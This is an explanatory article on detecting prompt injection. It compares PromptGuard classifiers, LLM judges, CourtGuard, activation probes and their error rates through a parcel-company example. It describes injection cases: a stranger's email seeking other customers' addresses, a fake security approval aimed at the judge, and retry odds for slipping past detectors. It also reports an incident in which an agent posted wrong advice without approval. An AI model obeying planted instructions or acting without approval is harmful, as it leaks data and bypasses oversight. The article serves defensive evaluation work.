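Version 2 therefore labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The label doesn't depend on whether the text would cause harm or whether the attack would work, so a joking request to forget the rules and talk like a pirate should get the malicious label, while an open request for something dangerous shouldn't. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that explicit attacks suit a small classifier because their wording is repetitive and predictable. For subtler attacks they recommend adding AlignmentCheck, a larger model that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal.

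The customer's and the stranger's emails would probably both pass version 2, although the customer's remark about ignoring a previous message might raise her email's score. The company could lower the threshold for emails, but this would mainly catch more texts that sound like overrides, such as the customer's, and wouldn't restore the missing "injection" label.

Meta's developer page nevertheless calls version 2 a drop-in replacement for version 1 in all uses, and says it detects both prompt injections and jailbreaks. Both statements could mislead a developer who had used the "injection" label to filter web pages. The code would need only small changes, but the new classifier would not target everything the old one did.

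There is still a reasonable case for the narrower detector. When Meta released version 1, it argued that less motivated attackers fall back on familiar phrases, which are easy to detect. It also argued that the elaborate prompts needed to overcome a large model's safety training tend to be easier for a small classifier to recognise. An attacker then needs a prompt elaborate enough to get past the model but not so conspicuous that the classifier catches it. This constraint helps only against attacks that have to overcome safety training. Looking up an address is part of the parcel assistant's normal work, so the stranger may not need an elaborate prompt.

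Meta recommends fine-tuning the classifier on an application's own data. The parcel company has plenty of genuine complaints to use as benign examples, which could reduce false positives. It probably has few real attacks, so it would have to invent most of the malicious examples.

Small classifiers also lack information about tools. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, points out that PromptGuard 2 cannot represent descriptions of the functions an agent can call. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, calls this a limit of the architecture, which may be too strong, since a developer could paste the descriptions into the text. But they would use up some of the classifier's 512-token input, and nothing in Meta's account of the training suggests that the classifier has learned to use them.

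### A language model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that explains what counts as an attack. The developer inserts the suspicious text into this prompt and asks for a verdict, usually with a short explanation. This requires no training, and the developer can change the definition of an attack by editing a few sentences. LlamaFirewall has a scanner that lets developers write such prompts.

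Unlike a small classifier, a judge can take the application's purpose into account. The parcel company could tell it that the assistant summarises complaints for staff, that customers often ask for refunds and changes of address, and that nobody outside the company should receive other customers' details. With this information, a capable judge would have good reason to pass the customer's email and flag the stranger's, even though the stranger's contains no suspicious phrases. It would still lack any facts left out of the prompt, such as whether the work address belongs to the customer.

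This flexibility makes detection slower. The judge took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds in two examples that Chennabasappa and colleagues print from a test with Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta. The smaller PromptGuard 2 would take about a fiftieth of that time to check a full 512 tokens. The developer also pays to process the definition, the context and the examples again for every email.

A judge can also be hard to adjust. If a classifier flags too many emails, the developer can raise its threshold, but a judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold. Rewording the judge's prompt may change its behaviour a great deal. Fomin gave the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, four different prompts, and it caught between 11 and 93 percent of planted instructions depending on the prompt. It caught the most when told to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt it also flagged 91 percent of the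 harmless emails in one collection.

The developer can instead ask the model for a confidence score, as OpenAI does in its check on tool calls, and compare it with a threshold. But the model generates this score in the same way as the rest of its answer, so a confidence of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70 percent of such texts are attacks. The developer therefore has to test thresholds on real examples.

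The stranger can also address the judge, as Willison warned, perhaps by claiming that the company's security team has already approved the message. Chennabasappa and colleagues suggest two precautions for AlignmentCheck. They keep tool results out of its input, so that it receives only the agent's reasoning and actions, and they scan that input with PromptGuard first. The first precaution doesn't work for a judge that screens incoming emails, because it has to read them. PromptGuard can still scan the emails first, but it might miss a false approval that doesn't sound like an override.

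#### CourtGuard

Some detectors use several models to reach a verdict. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) is set up like a court. One model argues that a text is a prompt injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third, the judge, decides after receiving both arguments. All three can run on a local computer, which helps companies that don't want to send private text to an outside service.

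In the stranger's case, the prosecution could argue that someone with a broken vase doesn't need other people's addresses. The defence could reply that a damaged van might have affected everyone on the route and that the writer wants to compare experiences. The customer would also get a defence, so a judge that might flag the words "ignore my previous message" would also see an innocent explanation for them.

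Wu and Maslowski compared this arrangement with a single judge on three small models. With Gemma-3-12b, the court correctly passed 74 percent of harmless texts that contained typical attack words, compared with 58 percent for the single judge. But it caught only 74 percent of attack emails, while the single judge caught 96 percent. With Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, the court caught more attack emails than the single judge, but still only 26 percent. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall.

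Wu and Maslowski suggest a possible reason. The single judge often seemed to start from a verdict, sometimes giving it in the opening sentences despite instructions not to. This may have allowed it to use associations from its training that it couldn't put into words, while the court's judge had to weigh two written arguments. Requiring a defence for every text may also make attacks look more innocent. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Its prompts may also have favoured Gemma, because Wu and Maslowski tuned them on 19 examples with that model and then reused them for the other two.

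The court needs three model calls, for the prosecution, defence and judge, instead of one. The prosecution and defence can run at the same time, so the user waits for roughly two calls, which may still take several seconds on a local computer. All three models read the attacker's text, since the judge checks the original prompt as well as the arguments. A planted sentence could therefore influence any of them, but the attack succeeds only if it changes the judge's verdict.

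### Probes on a model's activations

A language model computes thousands of activations for each token before it produces any output, and these numbers may contain information about the text that the model's answer doesn't reveal. Ye and colleagues used probes on activations to study role labels, and a detector can use similar probes to look for attacks.

Fomin's main probe reads Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights. He formats the text as a user's message and runs the model on it. At each of its 32 layers, the model computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. Fomin keeps only the last layer's vector for the last token of the user's message, just before the markers that open the assistant's turn. He chooses a token at the end because each token's vector can contain information about earlier tokens but not later ones.

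The probe then applies logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics. If h is the vector, the score is:

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

To compute w · h, the probe multiplies each of the 4,096 activations by its own weight and adds up the results. If a weight is positive, a larger activation raises the score. The constant b shifts all scores up or down. Fomin fitted the weights on labelled texts from a collection of about 105,000, using L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the weights to discourage very large ones. Fitting takes minutes. If the application is already running the model, the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per text. The score is continuous, and its threshold is adjustable.

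The best place to read the activations depends on the kind of attack. On one collection of attack emails, the probe caught 71 percent when it read the last token of the user's message and 29 percent when it read the last marker before the model's answer. On a collection of harmful requests, it caught 43 percent at the last user token and 65 percent at the marker. Fomin uses the last user token as a sensible default.

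The position of the token the probe reads matters even more once the parcel assistant fetches emails with a tool. The email comes after the customer's question in the sequence, so the vector at the last token of her question contains no information about the email. The probe would have to read a token at the end of the email or later. There it could also draw on the customer's question and the list of available tools, which the model has already processed, unlike a classifier that receives only the email.

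If Llama-3.1-8B represents a request aimed at the assistant differently from a request aimed at staff, the probe could give the stranger's email a high score even though its wording is ordinary. Fomin's probes caught more planted instructions than PromptGuard 2 at the same false positive rate. But the probe might also flag the customer's email. When Fomin left a collection of Enron business emails out of the training data, the probe flagged about 17 percent of them. The probe's weights capture whatever separated the malicious texts from the benign ones in training, which may include the format of a collection as well as signs of an attack.

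A developer can't see which concepts led to the probe's score, because a single activation usually reflects many unrelated concepts. Fomin also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature would match one concept, so a developer could see which concepts led to a flag. Compared with a probe that used the activations directly, a probe that used these features was less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B but more accurate on Gemma-3-27B.

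A probe can also score every token as the text arrives, so an application could stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks, describes how to train probes to do this. Each training example has one label for the entire text, so the developer has to decide how the token scores relate to that label. One option is to take the highest score so far, but then a brief, mistaken spike is enough to flag the text. In the paper's comparison, a method that smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and gives some tokens more weight in the loss performed better.

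Companies that rent out models normally return only text, not activations, so the parcel company can't fit a probe to a rented model, although the provider could. Fomin suggests that the company could instead use a probe while developing a detector and then train an ordinary text classifier to imitate the probe, or run a small open model alongside the rented one and attach the probe to that. This second model has to process every email, which takes far more computation than the probe, and its activations may not reflect how the rented model processes the same text. The choice of open model can also determine whether the probe works. On one collection of attacks against tool-using agents, Fomin's probe caught 98.9 percent using activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none using those from Qwen-3.5-2B.

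## What a detector's error rates mean in use

A developer choosing between detectors will mostly compare their recall, which is the share of attacks they flag, and their false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items they flag. Suppose the parcel company tries a detector on 200 known attacks and 5,000 ordinary complaints. If the detector flags 150 of the attacks and 50 of the complaints, its recall is 75 percent and its false positive rate is 1 percent.

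The 75 percent rate applies only to attacks like the 200 tested, and the 1 percent rate only to complaints like the 5,000 tested. The company can't work out from these rates alone what share of its alarms will be real, because that also depends on how often attacks arrive.

### The threshold

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but also reduces recall. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for version 1 of Meta's PromptGuard, counting only its "injection" label as a flag.

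| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would accept wrongly blocking 3 percent of harmless use. Lowering that rate to 1 percent required a threshold of 0.99988, because the classifier gave some harmless texts scores very close to 1. The higher threshold also reduced recall by almost half.

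A fair comparison of two detectors therefore needs the same false positive rate for both. Many papers use recall at 1 percent false positives. The tester sorts the harmless texts by score, sets the threshold so that only the top 1 percent exceed it, and measures the share of attacks that score above it. The tester can set the threshold after seeing the scores, but the parcel company has to set its own in advance, and its customers' complaints may score differently from the harmless texts in the test.

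Small tests can't measure such low rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on 40 harmless texts, its actual false positive rate could still be about 7 percent, since a detector with that rate would pass all 40 about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, a test with no false alarms on n harmless texts supports a claim that the rate is at most 3/n. The company would need about 300 harmless complaints without a false alarm to support a claim of at most 1 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

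### What AUC leaves out

Papers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every attack above every harmless item gets 1.

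Chennabasappa and colleagues report both AUC and recall at 1 percent false positives for Meta's classifiers, on English text:

| Classifier | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | .987 | 21.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | .98 | 97.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, smaller version | .995 | 88.7% |

PromptGuard 1 has a slightly higher AUC than the larger PromptGuard 2 model. But at a 1 percent false positive rate, PromptGuard 1 catches about a fifth of the attacks, while PromptGuard 2 catches nearly all of them.

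These numbers are compatible because false positive rates below 1 percent take up only a hundredth of the curve's width. If PromptGuard 1 caught every attack at false positive rates above 1 percent, its AUC could be as high as 0.01 × 0.212 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.992. A detector can therefore have an AUC of 0.99 and miss about four attacks in five at any threshold the company would tolerate. The larger PromptGuard 2 catches at least 97.5 percent of attacks at false positive rates above 1 percent, so its AUC is at least 0.99 × 0.975 = 0.965.

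Meta prints the .98 with fewer digits than the other values, so the top two rows may be in the wrong order. Comparing the smaller PromptGuard 2 with PromptGuard 1 supports the same point without relying on that figure. The smaller model's AUC is only .008 higher, but its recall is 67.5 percentage points higher.

Meta ran this test on a private collection, so outsiders can't repeat it. The collection came from datasets that Meta hadn't used for training, which makes the test harder than one on familiar data. But the test measures how well the classifier detects jailbreak techniques, the narrower task Meta chose for version 2, so the 97.5 percent figure doesn't show how often it would catch the stranger's polite request for addresses.

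### How many alarms are real

Suppose one email in 1,000 to the parcel company contains an attack, and the company's detector has 97.5 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. Of 100,000 emails, 100 contain attacks and 99,900 don't. On average, the detector flags 97.5 of the attacks and 999 of the harmless emails, so only about 9 percent of the 1,096.5 flagged emails contain attacks.

In general, if p is the share of items that are attacks:

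share of alarms that are real = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Perfect recall would raise the result only from 8.9 to 9.1 percent. Fewer false positives help much more, as the same calculation shows for other rates, with recall still at 97.5 percent:

| Emails that contain an attack | Real alarms at 1% false positives | Real alarms at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
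| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

The company is unlikely to know which row applies to it. Attacks may also come in bursts. There might be none for a month and then 200 in one afternoon, and most alarms that afternoon would be real.

Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what happens to flagged emails. If the company gets 2,000 emails a day, the detector raises about 22 alarms, two of them real. An employee can read 22 emails in a few minutes, but may stop reading carefully after finding ten false alarms for each real one. If the application silently drops flagged emails instead, about 20 customers a day never get an answer.

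Test collections usually contain a much larger share of attacks than a mailbox does, which makes popular measures such as precision and F1 higher than they would be in use. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On a test set that is half attacks, the company's detector would have a precision of 99 percent and an F1 of 0.98, but in the mailbox with one attack per 1,000 emails, its F1 is 0.16.

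### Leaving out whole datasets

These calculations assume that a detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same outside the test. Fomin examined this assumption for probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. He combined 18 public datasets into one of about 105,000 texts, 47 percent of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions planted in emails, tables, code and tool results. The harmless texts include business emails and ordinary questions.

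He then tested the probes in two ways. In standard cross-validation, he mixed the texts from all the datasets, split them into five parts, and tested on each part after training on the other four. The training and test texts therefore came from the same datasets. In the stricter test, he trained on all the datasets except one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. He merged two similar password datasets, which left 17 rounds.

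| Model that the probe reads | AUC, standard test | AUC, whole datasets left out | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With an AUC of 0.996, a random harmless text scores higher than a random attack in 0.4 percent of pairs. With an AUC of 0.912, this happens in 8.8 percent of pairs, or 22 times as often.

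The fall varied greatly between datasets. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the Enron business emails when its training data included none of them, but only 0.8 percent when it included some. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent on one mixed dataset of attacks and harmless prompts, but from 97.9 to 96.7 percent on another. The two tests used different samples from each dataset, so these differences are approximate.

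Some of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores across probes. Fomin calculated the 0.912 from the combined scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Pooling can't explain the whole fall, because the probes also ranked texts poorly within some datasets. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code, a single probe produced all the scores and the AUC was 0.655.

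Thresholds did not carry over well between datasets either. The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. If the parcel company copied a threshold from someone else's test, its error rates could be very different from the published ones.

### Dataset shortcuts

Standard tests can overrate a detector because texts in a dataset often share features that reveal their source, which Fomin calls dataset shortcuts. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless texts. A probe can classify every text in these 11 datasets correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. For example, one dataset of attack emails puts "Subject:" and "Body:" in every text. A probe could learn to treat this layout as a sign of an attack. It would then score well on other texts from that dataset but also flag a customer's harmless email that has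 the same layout.

The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 89.1 percent of the time using the activations directly, and 96.6 percent of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into more interpretable features. Chance accuracy is about 6 percent.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin compared the weight that a probe gives a feature after training on all the datasets with the weight it gives when one dataset is missing. For feature j, he calculated:

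retention of j = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight of j without that dataset / weight of j with all datasets)

A feature that helps identify attacks in general should keep most of its weight when one dataset is left out, so its retention should be near 1. If the weight nearly disappears or changes sign, the feature was useful mainly because of that dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 28.

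Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the fall in AUC. When he removed the 14 features on Llama, the average AUC on the mixed datasets changed by 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a dataset of attack emails but fell by 34.4 points on attacks against agents. Information about the source of a text therefore seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack. Fomin tried seven remedies in total, and the best one raised average accuracy by 0.7 points.

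The parcel company would have the same problem if it fine-tuned a classifier on genuine complaints and staff-written attacks. The classifier could learn to tell invented emails from genuine ones instead of attacks from complaints. If the company tested it on more emails from the same two sources, the results would look excellent. A better test would use attacks written by people who had no part in the training data, and complaints from a different year or inbox.

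### Recall by kind of attack

Recall can also differ widely between kinds of attack, which a single overall figure doesn't show. Fomin compared his probe with several existing detectors, including LlamaGuard 3 (Meta's classifier for harmful content) and a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's results come from the test that leaves out whole datasets.

| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Planted in emails, tables or code | Planted in tool results | Password extraction |
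|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | not tested | 100.0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | not tested | 15.2% |
| Llama judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 3.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 91.5% | 68.7% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.5 | 6.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 99.2% | 79.2% |

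Fomin works for a security vendor and designed the probe that looks strongest in most of this table. The comparison also includes many attacks that PromptGuard 2 was not meant to catch, such as openly harmful requests, and counts them as misses. LlamaGuard has yet another task and does far better on harmful requests than on anything else.

The detectors' false positive rates differ too much to compare the rows directly. Fomin writes in his introduction that, at matched false positive rates, probes beat PromptGuard 2 on indirect attacks. The figures in his appendix contradict this for attacks planted in emails, tables and code. When he raised the probe's threshold until its false positive rate matched PromptGuard 2's 0.4 percent, the probe caught 20.5 percent of these attacks and PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3 percent. PromptGuard 2 also caught more jailbreaks, 48.5 percent to the probe's 20.4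 percent. When he matched the higher false positive rates of LlamaGuard and the judge, the probe still caught more of the planted attacks than they did.

PromptGuard 2's perfect score on password extraction also calls for some caution, because every text in that dataset includes the same instructions to keep a password secret. A detector that reacted to those instructions would flag every text, even if it couldn't recognise attempts to extract the password. The dataset has no harmless texts with the same instructions, so Fomin's results can't rule this out.

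Recall means little by itself, as two other small classifiers show. Deepset's caught more than 99.9 percent of planted instructions but flagged 82.4 percent of harmless texts. ProtectAI's, which LLM Guard uses, flagged only 4.2 percent of harmless texts but caught just 8 percent of planted instructions.

#### The judge's prompt

The Llama judge's low recall on planted instructions was partly due to its prompt. Fomin tested his four prompts on about 10,000 texts from three datasets of planted instructions and three harmless datasets. The table below adds the prompts' false positive rates, and its last column applies the base-rate formula to his results, assuming one attack per 1,000 items.

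| Prompt | Recall | False positives | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Names indirect injection as the threat | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

If a paper reported only recall, the security analyst prompt would look like the best choice. In the parcel company's mailbox, however, it would flag almost one in five harmless emails and raise about 200 false alarms for every correct one. The number of false alarms could be much higher, because this prompt flagged 91 percent of the harmless emails in one collection.

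Rewording a prompt can improve both error rates at once, which moving a threshold can't do. When Fomin named the threat in the prompt, recall more than doubled and false positives fell by almost two thirds. He also asked the judge to reason before answering, but on attack texts it always reached its output limit before giving a verdict. An application that fails open would have let all of those attacks through.

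### The best detector changes with the test

Fomin's results mostly concern one kind of detector, but other researchers have found similar problems with several kinds. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts. The simplest used word frequencies. Others used embeddings or fine-tuned language models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa), and some added hand-written rules for spotting signs of attempts to override instructions. They tested the detectors on familiar data and on three unfamiliar collections, and repeated the training with three different splits of the data.

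The detectors were ranked by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless texts, and by recall at a 1 percent false positive rate.

| Test data | Best by macro-F1 | Best by recall at 1% false positives | That recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks and harmless prompts | RoBERTa, with or without rules | DeBERTa | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa | RoBERTa with rules | 46% |
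| Injections and harmless prompts that contain typical attack words | Word frequencies | DeBERTa | 35% |
| A larger standard collection of injections | Embeddings with rules | RoBERTa with rules | 12% |

In every test, a company that chose the detector with the highest macro-F1 would not have chosen the one with the highest recall at a 1 percent false positive rate.

Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard's ready-made injection scanner. On the standard collection, it had higher recall than the other detectors they compared, at both 1 and 5 percent false positives. On the harmless prompts with attack words, its recall was zero at 1 percent false positives and 0.3 percent at 5 percent. A company could therefore install or reject the scanner depending on which of these results it read. The parcel company's mailbox resembles the harder test in at least one respect, because some customers write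 "ignore my previous message".

Some of these numbers rest on very few texts. The familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm means a rate of 2.5 percent. The test with attack words has 339 harmless prompts, so a 1 percent limit allows three false alarms. DeBERTa's recall in that test also had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across training splits. The evidence that the detectors' ranking changes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact ranking.

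A better threshold may not solve the problem. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on data like its training data still flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. They then tried every threshold for the three kinds of detector they had trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and at most 10 percent false positives on these prompts. At its best threshold, their fine-tuned DeBERTa model still wrongly flagged an average of 23 percent of these prompts.

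These prompts were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't estimate false positives on ordinary traffic. The rates matter more for an IT help desk, whose users often ask about passwords and attacks, than for a parcel company. Training on similar examples nearly eliminated false positives on harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had selected or written themselves, but many remained on prompts from other sources. The threshold chosen on validation data was also unstable, ranging from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs of the same DeBERTa model with different random starting points.

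#### PromptGuard 2 across tests

PromptGuard 2 now has results from enough testers to show how much its recall depends on the attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested it and 14 other detectors on tool results from two benchmarks for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA. For PromptGuard 2's larger version, the published results include:

| Tester | Attacks | False positives | Recall |
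|---|---|---|---|
| Chennabasappa and colleagues | Explicit jailbreaks, private collection | 1% | 97.5% |
| Liu | Planted in AgentDojo tool results | 1% | 69.4% |
| Liu | Planted in τ-bench product names | 1% | 57.9% |
| Fomin | Jailbreaks | 0.4% | 48.5% |
| Fomin | Planted in emails, tables or code | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Liu | Planted in BIPIA emails, tables or code | 1% | 10.4% |

Many of BIPIA's planted instructions ask for an unrelated task or a change to the answer, and don't need an explicit override. The stranger's request for addresses is more like these attacks than the explicit jailbreaks in Meta's test. If the detector caught 10.4 percent of attacks instead of 97.5 percent, and there was still one attack per 1,000 emails, only 1 percent of the parcel company's alarms would be real.

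Liu also found the opposite pattern in PIGuard. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo. Its public training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. PIGuard was also among the strongest detectors in Mozilla.ai's test on instructions planted in emails and tables. If those emails and tables came from BIPIA, which contains both, PIGuard's scores on that test may be a poor guide to how it would handle the parcel company's mail.

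False alarms add up over a task as well. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of harmless AgentDojo tool results. A typical task needs several results, so PIGuard would have interrupted 59.8 percent of tasks. PromptGuard 2's larger version flagged 0.6 percent of the results and would have interrupted 2.1 percent of tasks. In Liu's results, a detector that raised few false alarms on AgentDojo usually raised few on τ-bench, but its rank for catching attacks on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on the other. The parcel company may therefore find it easier to predict how much a detector will annoy customers than how many attacks it will stop.

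### Attackers who adapt and try again

All of these tests use fixed attacks, so they show how a detector handles unfamiliar data but not how it handles someone trying to get past that particular detector. Unfamiliar data can be harmless, such as a new complaint form or a customer writing in Portuguese, and it can affect both recall and false positives. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence to find texts the detector misses. Fomin notes that a detector could do well in his test and still be vulnerable to such an attacker, and Liu therefore treats his own recall figures as upper bounds.

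In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They argue that tests with fixed attacks overstate how robust a defence is.

Even an attacker who learns nothing can benefit from trying again. If a detector catches each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets past it is:

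1 − rⁿ

For a detector that catches 95 percent of attacks, the chance over 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

| Recall | One attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Independence means that knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of the next. The attempts are not independent if the stranger sends the same email 20 times to a classifier that always gives the same text the same score. If the classifier catches the first copy, it catches all of them. The formula fits better for a judge whose verdicts vary between runs, as FlowJudge's did in Mozilla.ai's test.

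Reworded attempts are often not independent either, because they may share a weakness or strength. In an extreme case, the detector always misses one kind of attack, which 5 percent of attackers use, and always catches the rest. Those 5 percent succeed on their first attempt and the others fail all 20 times, so the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets through is still 5 percent after 20 attempts.

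Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. If he makes his attempts as different as possible, each may test a different weakness, and his overall chance of success can exceed 64 percent. He can do better still if he finds out which attempts failed, because his later attempts may then each have more than a 5 percent chance. The 64 percent figure illustrates how quickly small chances add up, but it isn't a forecast or an upper limit.

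The company can also make repeated attempts harder by not telling senders that a detector flagged their email, and by holding all further mail from a sender after the first alarm. Nineteen alarms from one address would stand out even among many false ones. But an attacker can use a new address for each attempt, and then the alarms look like any others.

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector and the model follows the planted instruction. Suppose the model does so 30 percent of the time. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percent, and at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds 26 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to follow the attacks the detector misses as the ones it catches. If the texts that pass are mostly subtle requests that look like ordinary work, the model may follow them more often than average.

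## What changes when the model can call tools

Vendors of guardrail products often claim to catch about 95 percent of attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls that a failing grade by the standards of web security. Yet the parcel company could probably accept a detector that misses one attack in twenty, as long as its assistant only answers questions.

The argument that an assistant with tools needs better safeguards rests on four premises: it reads more text by strangers in each task, it can do harm without a person acting on its output, some of its actions can't be reversed, and one mistake can affect the steps that follow. Each premise fits some of the company's three stages better than others.

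### The tool-call loop

Before a model can call a tool, it needs a description of it. The parcel company's developers write one for each function, with a name, a sentence about what the function does and a list of the values it needs. The refund function, for example, needs a parcel number and an amount. When a customer asks where her refund is, the application then runs this loop:

1. The application sends the model the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's question.
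2. The model writes either an answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which names a function and gives its values.
3. The application checks the form of the call and runs the function, using the company's own login to the mailbox or the refund system.
4. The application adds the tool result to the end of the sequence and sends the longer sequence back to the model.

Her question might take four rounds: one to find the parcel, one to read her emails, one to issue the refund and one to confirm it. The developers wrote the loop, but the model's output determines how many rounds it takes and which functions run. The company's login works for every call, no matter whose text led to it. OpenAI likewise tells security teams in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone authorized.

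Developers can write each connection themselves or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Willison describes it as a standard for making tools available to systems built on language models. With MCP, a service provider runs a server, a program that lists its tools and executes them on request. The application gets the list from the server, copies the tool descriptions into the model's input and forwards the model's calls to the server. The parcel company could add a courier's tracking service this way in an afternoon.

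The courier would then supply text to the model through both tool descriptions and tool results. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after a customer has approved it. The company can read the code of a tool that runs on its own machines and stay on one version. But even a tool with an honest operator can deliver hostile text. For example, a connector to GitHub, where programmers share code, passes on whatever a stranger wrote in a project's introductory file.

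### More text by strangers

At the first stage, the only outside text is the customer's question, but at the third stage a single request can bring in several emails, a tracking record and notes from the customer database. In Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark, which covers 24 workplace services, planted text often enters through one service and causes harm through another. In one scenario, the attacker alters a note in a customer database, and the agent then emails an account summary to the attacker's address.

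Suppose again that one item in 1,000 contains an attack. A task that reads one item has a 0.1 percent chance of encountering an attack, and a task that reads 30 items has about a 3 percent chance.

The premise separates the first stage from the other two better than it separates the second from the third. A second-stage assistant that summarises 200 emails every morning meets an attack on 18 percent of mornings, even though it has no tools that act. An assistant that uses tools to handle a refund might open only three emails. But tools let the model's own output determine what it reads next. If a stranger's email mentions a web page and the assistant opens it, the stranger has supplied a second, longer text.

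### Harm without a reader

At the first stage, a misquoted price causes harm only if a customer relies on it. At the second stage, a planted email could insert a false claim into a summary that a manager has already approved compensation, but an employee would still have to believe it and pay. At the third stage, the application itself can pay within seconds of reading the email.

A human reader offers less protection than this contrast suggests. In early 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, and the answer was wrong. Another employee followed it, and for about two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't cleared to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest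 severity rating. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* includes the company's statement that nobody mishandled user data.

No attacker took part in the incident, and the agent changed nothing itself. But a planted instruction could produce bad advice as easily as a model's own error can, and the same trusting reader would receive it. Meta's spokesperson said that further checks by the employee would have prevented the incident. The same is true of most second-stage attacks, where somebody has a chance to notice the problem. In the third stage, there may be no such chance.

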